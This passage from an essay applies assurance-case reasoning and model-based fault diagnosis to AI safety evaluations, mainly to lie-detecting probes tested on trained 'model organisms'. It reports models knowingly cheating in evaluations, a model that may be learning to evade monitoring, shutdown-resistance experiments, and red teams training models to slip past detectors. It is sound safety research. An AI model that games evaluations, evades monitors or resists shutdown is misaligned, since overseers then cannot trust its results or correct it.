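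In a progress report, METR (2025) blamed models' cheating on misalignment, because the models knew that users didn't want them to cheat and did it anyway. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to the news site The Decoder, UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, and thinks that training techniques strongly shape the behaviour. These explanations are compatible, since training that rewards cheating may produce a model that cheats knowingly.

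METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but also that Astra was harder to monitor. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 of those cases. If Astra received 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. The number of flags cannot show which happened, though OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favour Astra.

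### When was one change enough?

Among these experiments, moving the shutdown to the end of the task came closest to changing a single condition. It was informative because a strong survival drive and a drive to finish the task would lead to different results. METR's three scores for Sol also differ only in the scoring rule, because they come from the same runs. They show how much the result depends on that rule but add no evidence about what Sol could have done honestly.

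The shelf experiment suggests that steering, too, can alter several things inside a model, even though researchers add only one vector. A study can check the method on a model whose behaviour under test is known in advance, as *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* does. For other models, researchers would need to try many unrelated vectors as controls to see how often one has an equally large effect.

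In its reply to Anthropic, METR changed the questions, the hints, the prompt and the definition of faithfulness. It could still isolate the effects of two changes, because it scored the same runs under both definitions and compared hints of different difficulty. The prompt's effect was harder to isolate, because without the prompt the models ignored most hints, which left too few runs to study. The prompt told models to use the hints, which may have made them more willing to mention the hints, and a model with a harmful plan of its own would have no such encouragement.

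## How do assurance engineers search for the broken assumption?

Researchers who can't change one assumption at a time can still track what each result rules out. Assurance engineers, who have to justify relying on systems such as self-driving cars, write down the whole argument that a system is safe, along with every doubt about it. Computer scientists have developed model-based diagnosis to find every set of faults that fits the results so far.

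### Recording a failure in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It is usually a tree in which the top claim depends on narrower claims and each branch ends in evidence or an assumption. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, put two claims above each piece of evidence, one for what somebody measured and one for what the measurement means. "The Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.87 on prompted lies" reports a measurement, and "the probe detects lying" interprets it. A critic can reject the interpretation without disputing the measurement.

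A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some claim, evidence or inference in a safety case. It may start as a vague note that something seems wrong. Engineers investigate it and either sustain or refute it. If they sustain it, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept as a residual risk. If they refute it, the original argument stands, but they can keep the defeater on record for anyone who later has the same doubt.

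Cooney and colleagues handled a doubt about labels in much this way, though not in a formal safety case. After their checking model flagged many labels in a test of lies about hazardous knowledge, they also checked another team's version of that test. The model flagged only one label there as plainly wrong, and they judged that label correct, which refutes the doubt about it. The model also flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous, and in a safety case those would remain open defeaters until somebody examined them.

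In a safety case, a failed test is counter-evidence, meaning a result much less probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that the probe works as well on trained lies as on prompted lies, and its AUROC on trained lies is only 0.75. If an AUROC that low has a probability of 2% when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the result is 20 times more probable if the claim is false, so engineers would mark the claim as false.

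They would not mark the claims above it as false, though. Bloomfield and colleagues mark claims as true, false or unsupported. A safety case might argue that a model is honest because a reliable lie detector found nothing. If the detector turns out to be unreliable, the claim that the model is honest becomes unsupported rather than false.

These rules show how much of a case a failure affects, but not what to repair. If a low-level claim fails, the fault could even lie higher up, in how the top claim was divided. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that there can be "no uncontested rule for propagation of doubt" and that calculation cannot determine which parts of a case to change, which is much the same as what Duhem said about physics.

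### Two ways of dealing with doubts

Engineers differ on whether to begin with reasons to believe a claim or reasons to doubt it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, argue that confidence in a claim should come from eliminating the reasons to doubt it. Their method, now known as eliminative argumentation, starts with a list of ways in which the claim could be wrong. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, calls a doubt about a claim a rebutting defeater and a doubt about evidence an undermining defeater. Engineers call a doubt about the step from evidence to claim an undercutting defeater. For the claim that the Apollo probe catches at least 95% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, the three might be:

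- **Rebutting.** With the correct threshold, the probe catches only 73.2% of the lies in one test.
- **Undermining.** The code that produced the published figure doesn't calculate the threshold as described.
- **Undercutting.** Lies told in a short role-play may not resemble the lies that matter in deployment.

Correcting the code removes the undermining defeater but not the undercutting one, because even a correctly measured detection rate applies only to the lies in the test.

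Engineers can score an assurance case by counting the doubts, or defeaters, they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a case with nine of its ten defeaters resolved scores 9|10. The score doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the unresolved one may be the only serious one. The score also gets worse when someone finds a new defeater, although the system is no less safe than before.

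BlackBerry QNX, a software company, uses the method and says it takes advantage of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one is trying to show. An engineer trying to show that a system is safe will tend to overlook its faults, so the company asks the engineer to argue that the system is unsafe.

In Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024), engineers first build a positive argument and then challenge it with specific doubts, called defeaters. They aim for indefeasible confidence, which requires that no remaining doubt could change the verdict. While a defeater is open, the claim it targets is unsupported, and so are the claims that depend on it, up to the top claim. Engineers therefore can't call the case complete until they have refuted each defeater, changed the argument to deal with it, or explicitly accepted it as a residual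 risk.

Both methods depend on someone thinking of the right doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, in which engineers look systematically for ways a system could cause harm, and they leave that search to separate work.

### Indicators attached to claims

Engineers also need to notice when a claim that was true at approval becomes false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers know which claim to re-examine.

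Suppose a company relies on the claim that its lie-detecting probe flags 1% of ordinary answers. Each week it runs the probe on 10,000 ordinary answers and expects about 100 flags. It sets the limit at 150, a count that chance alone would almost never produce. If the probe flags 240 answers one week, the company should stop relying on the 1% figure, but it doesn't have to abandon the rest of its safety case.

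An indicator narrows the search to one claim, but that claim depends on its own auxiliary assumptions, so the company still has to find the cause. Its users may have started asking different questions, an update may have shifted the model's scores, the model may be lying more often, or the count may be wrong.

An indicator narrows the search further if it measures an assumption directly instead of its consequences. OPERA's measurement of neutrino speed depended on the delay in an optical fibre, which changed by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008. If the researchers had measured the delay every month and investigated any change over 5 nanoseconds, they would have found the fault about three years before they announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. But they would have had to think of monitoring the fibre.

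### A structured argument about what a model believes

An appendix to *Did you lie?* applies these ideas to advanced AI. It sketches the argument a developer would need to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Nobody can check this claim directly, so the argument reduces it to quantities researchers can measure, such as the share of lies a detector misses, and to assumptions about whether those measurements apply in deployment.

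Some invented numbers show how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose the probability that the model has the belief is 30% before the test. The detector misses 10% of models that have it and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. If it doesn't flag this model, the probability falls to:

> (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.04

The developer can then claim a probability below 5%, but the claim fails if the detector's miss rate in deployment is above about 12%. The Did-You-Lie probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained organisms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it would have missed 69% of the lies. With that miss rate, the probability would fall only from 30% to 23%.

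To measure a miss rate that might apply in deployment, Cooney and colleagues propose a game between two teams. A red team builds models that lie, and a blue team tries to catch them without too many false alarms. They identify three gaps in the argument from the game's results to the claim about deployment:

- The red team can use only lies that some existing method can expose.
- A model that recognises the game might lie more clumsily in it than in deployment.
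- The red team has less computing power, less data and less freedom in training than a leading AI company, so its models' lies may be easier to detect than those of a real misaligned model.

The red team could partly make up for its smaller resources by training models directly to evade the detectors. This may also make the models' lies less clumsy, because researchers can easily check whether a lie got past a detector, and so can reward subtler ones. Cooney and colleagues did not train their own model organisms this way. They don't expect that anyone can currently make the whole argument with high confidence, and they aren't sure anyone ever will.

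In this argument, the drop in the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC counts against the assumption that error rates measured on prompted lies apply to trained lies. Without that assumption, the claim about the model's beliefs is unsupported. To repair the argument, the researchers would have to find out why the AUROC dropped.

### Finding every set of faults

Two 1987 papers in *Artificial Intelligence* set out how to search for such causes. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* gave the general theory, and de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* presented a program that found faults in circuits and chose what to measure next. De Kleer and Williams point out that troubleshooting and science have the same structure. When a device doesn't behave as its design predicts, an engineer who trusts the design blames the device, but a scientist whose theory doesn't match nature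 has to blame the theory, because nature cannot be faulty.

Both papers use a circuit with three multipliers, M₁, M₂ and M₃, and two adders, A₁ and A₂. Given the inputs, each multiplier should output 6. A₁ adds the outputs of M₁ and M₂, and A₂ adds those of M₂ and M₃, so both adders should output 12. A₂ does, but A₁ outputs 10.

A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations. Since A₁ has the wrong output, {M₁, M₂, A₁} is a conflict set. A less obvious one is {M₁, M₃, A₁, A₂}. If M₁ and A₁ work, M₂ must be sending 4 to make a total of 10. If M₃ and A₂ also work, A₂ should output 4 + 6 = 10, but it outputs 12.

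A diagnosis is a set of parts, or assumptions, whose failure would account for everything observed. It must be a hitting set, which is a set that includes at least one member of every conflict set. A hitting set is minimal if removing any member stops it from being one. Reiter proved that the minimal hitting sets are exactly the minimal diagnoses. The four here are {M₁}, {A₁}, {M₂, M₃} and {M₂, A₂}. M₂ alone is not a diagnosis, because if it were the only fault, A₂'s output would also have been wrong.

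Each of the five parts is either working or broken, which gives 32 combinations, and the two outputs rule out only five. An engineer doesn't have to examine the other 27 separately, because each contains at least one of the four minimal diagnoses.

The engineer needs another measurement to choose between the diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams recommend the one expected to leave the least uncertainty, given how often each part fails. If each part independently fails 1% of the time, any particular single fault is 99 times as probable as any particular pair, so the most likely diagnoses are that M₁ alone or A₁ alone has failed. The best next measurement is M₁'s output, which will be 4 if only M₁ is faulty and 6 if only A₁ is.

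A measurement can also reveal more faults than the existing diagnoses include. Suppose the engineer measures M₂'s output instead and finds 5. Each of the four diagnoses predicted 6 or 4, so all of them are wrong. Reiter shows that four new diagnoses replace them, each with three faults, such as {M₁, M₂, M₃}. He proved that if every existing diagnosis predicts whether a measurement will give a particular result, any new diagnosis consists of a rejected one plus at least one more fault.

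### Suspects in the Did-You-Lie failure

Engineers can apply the same method to the Did-You-Lie probe, treating the six assumptions behind a lie-detecting probe as the parts. The observations are that median AUROC fell from 0.87 on prompted lies to 0.75 on trained organisms, and that AUROC was 0.90–0.93 when a prompt led a model that was not fine-tuned to tell the gender lies. Cooney and colleagues tried a small neural network as well as linear classifiers, so assumption 2 here covers whichever classifier they chose.

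| Assumption | Could its failure explain the lower AUROC? | Does success on prompted gender lies clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The labelled lies are lies | Yes | No, because a prompt stated the user's gender, while the organisms had to acquire the belief in training |
| 2. The classifier can read honesty from the activations | Yes | Yes, unless fine-tuning changed how the activations carry it |
| 3. The probe tracks honesty and not something that accompanies it | Yes | Yes, unless it tracks an effect of the prompt |
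| 4. What the probe learned carries over to the new cases | Yes | No, because trained lies are a different kind of case |
| 5. The probe reads the right layer and token | Yes | Yes, unless fine-tuning moved the signal |
| 6. The threshold is correct | No, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold | Already cleared |

The drop makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} a conflict set, so without further information any of the five assumptions could be false. If the success on prompted lies rules out assumptions 2, 3 and 5 as faults, the conflict set shrinks to {1, 4}. The minimal diagnoses are then {1} and {4}, though both assumptions may be false.

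De Kleer and Williams would not so readily rule out a part because a test succeeded, since a faulty part may still give the right output for some inputs. For example, a multiplier stuck at 6 is correct whenever the answer should be 6. In their circuit, A₂'s correct output was useful because it contradicted a prediction, but it did not show that the parts that produced it were working.

Their caution matters here because Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so one probe succeeded on the prompted lies and a different one did poorly on the organisms. An investigator who clears assumptions 2, 3 and 5 also assumes that fine-tuning didn't affect them. This is least secure for assumption 3, because the prompt told the model to deny knowing the user's gender, and the probe may have responded to the model recalling that instruction. The organisms had no such prompt.

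If only 1 and 4 remain, the investigator can estimate how many of the labels would have to be wrong. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.91 on real trained lies, but some of the labelled lies are reflexes that it scores like honest answers. About 40% of the labelled lies would have to be reflexes to lower the AUROC to 0.75, since 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.5 is about 0.75. This estimate is rough because 0.75 is the median for all the organisms, not the figure for the gender organisms. But that error rate isn't absurd. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in only 60% or 78% of unfamiliar tasks, although a model can often do such tasks without using the belief.

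Researchers could separate the two possible causes by training several copies of a gender organism for different lengths of time, measuring how often each copy uses the belief in tasks such as translation, and testing the probe on each. If wrong labels are the cause, the AUROC should rise towards 0.91 as the copies use the belief more consistently, whereas if poor carry-over is the cause, it should stay near 0.75. A rise that stopped at about 0.83 would suggest that both assumptions were false. The experiment assumes that the tasks reveal the belief and that longer training doesn't itself make lies harder to detect.

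### What the search assumes

Model-based diagnosis can trace a failure only to the assumptions on its list. If the fault were an unlisted bug in the code that calculates AUROC, the method would still implicate the listed assumptions. The omission would show only if the contradiction remained after engineers dropped every listed assumption. This would rarely happen, because a false assumption could have almost any effect. Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions behind evaluations, which they admit is incomplete, would have the same problem.

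De Kleer and Williams also assume that a measurement doesn't affect the device and that a value stays the same once measured. These assumptions usually hold for circuits, but they may not hold for a language model, because a changed prompt or awareness of being tested can alter its behaviour.

Listing only minimal diagnoses can also mislead, because it relies on the assumption that any larger set containing a diagnosis is possible too. That assumption can fail when two faults cancel out, as swapped labels and a reversed score would.

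The opposite mistake is to forget that a larger set of faults may be the true diagnosis. If the OPERA researchers had found only the loose fibre, it would have counted as a sufficient diagnosis, and the list of minimal diagnoses would have left out the fast oscillator.

Reiter justifies preferring single faults by arguing that parts normally fail independently. Assumptions about a probe often don't fail independently, so an investigator should keep considering pairs of false assumptions for longer than an engineer would with a circuit.

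### Claims that survive every diagnosis

A company may have to decide what to say about a probe before anyone knows which of the remaining suspect assumptions failed. It can rescope its claims, that is, narrow them to the conditions where their support still holds. The safest rule is to keep only the claims that hold under every remaining diagnosis. The table applies this rule to the Did-You-Lie probe, supposing that only assumptions 1 and 4 are still suspect.

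| Claim | Only 1 is false | Only 4 is false | Both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe separates the prompted gender lies from honest answers | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A high score is some evidence that a trained organism is denying a hidden behaviour | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The probe detects trained lies about as well as prompted ones | May hold | Fails | Fails |
| The probe detects trained lies much less well than prompted ones | May fail | Holds | Holds |

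The company can keep the claims in the first two rows. It can keep the claim about hidden behaviour because that claim is not about belief. With an AUROC of 0.75, the probe scores a denial above an honest answer in three out of four pairs, whether the denials are lies or reflexes. The company has to withdraw the claim in the third row, and its critics the one in the fourth. If the labels are wrong, nobody has yet tested the probe properly on trained lies.

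Before relying on other evidence, the company should check whether that evidence depends on any of the assumptions that might explain the failed test. The monitor that read the organisms' reasoning did better than the probe, but it was scored against the same labels. If the organisms don't hold the beliefs on which those labels are based, the monitor's result no longer shows that it detects lying either.

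A shared assumption can greatly weaken a safety case that seems to have backup evidence. Suppose two pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. If they share an assumption that has an 8% chance of being false, and both are unsound when it is false, the chance is at least 8%.

Rescoping can also become an excuse. A developer could answer every failure by excluding the case that failed, and the remaining claim would never be wrong about anything already tested. A narrower claim should predict something new, as the repairs that Lakatos called progressive do. "The probe works except on our 13 organisms" predicts nothing about any other model, whereas "The probe works on lies that a prompt tells the model to tell" predicts success on prompted versions of the other organisms, such as the ones that fabricate citations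 or underperform at maths. Other researchers could test this prediction, because Cooney and colleagues published the prompts for all the organisms but ran the prompted comparison only for gender.

The probe's users must also be able to tell whether a new case falls within the narrower claim. An auditor who finds a suspicious answer usually won't know whether it came from a prompt or from training. In that case, a probe that works only on prompted lies helps much less than the auditor would expect from its scores, even if the narrower claim is true.

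### Weak and strong hopes for lie detection

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors, which require different amounts of evidence. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many auditing tools. A moderate signal is enough, and the detector can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

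The weak hope fits the practical aim of preventing harm, whatever a model believes. A model might also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it, and even perfect lie detection would not expose that goal. The argument for the strong hope is that a model would probably need to be aware of its goal to carry out a complicated plan over many conversations without being caught. Evidence of such a goal would also be more informative than a single harmful act, which might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

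Doubts about assumption 1 are far more damaging for the strong hope than for the weak hope, because the strong hope requires a red team to show what a model organism believes. The weak hope only requires it to show that the organism does something harmful.

The strong hope can't be achieved under any diagnosis, because the probes aren't accurate enough even on prompted lies. On GLM 5.1, an openly available model, the best single-layer detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it would miss 17% of lies. In the earlier example, that would leave a 7% probability that the model has the belief, above the 5% limit.

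The weak hope could still be true even if both suspected assumptions are false, and Cooney and colleagues call it plausible. It also passes the test for ruling out excuses, because it predicts that auditors with the probe will find hidden goals more often than auditors without it. The probe's remaining signal makes the weak hope reasonable, but their experiments didn't compare those two groups, so it remains unconfirmed. They add that improving tests of lie detectors may be no more useful than improving tests of auditing methods in general.

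### Is the rule too cautious?

Someone could object that a rule of keeping only the claims that hold under every diagnosis would leave almost nothing. Very many explanations of a failure are logically possible, and a strange enough one could threaten any claim. The rule would also penalise thorough developers, because a company that recorded 20 possible faults would have to give up more claims than a careless competitor that recorded two.

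One reply is that investigators can give some possibilities more weight than others. Under Assurance 2.0, they can accept a doubt as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant and explain why. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that only assumption 4 is false, a 28% chance that only assumption 1 is, and a 2% chance of something else. They could keep a claim that fails only in the last case, as long as they state the 2% risk. That risk might be acceptable if the probe is used to choose which conversations a person reads first, but not if it is the last safeguard against a catastrophe.

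This makes the rule workable, but it brings back the problem of where the probabilities come from. If investigators can't defend the 2%, they shouldn't rely on it for a high-stakes claim. To treat thorough developers fairly, a regulator can require every developer to search for doubts and let outsiders add to each developer's list, so that a short list doesn't count as evidence of safety.

A company that withdraws a claim about a method can still use the method. For example, it can use the Did-You-Lie probe to choose which answers to examine more closely. A wrong score then wastes little more than a reviewer's time, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof of honesty.
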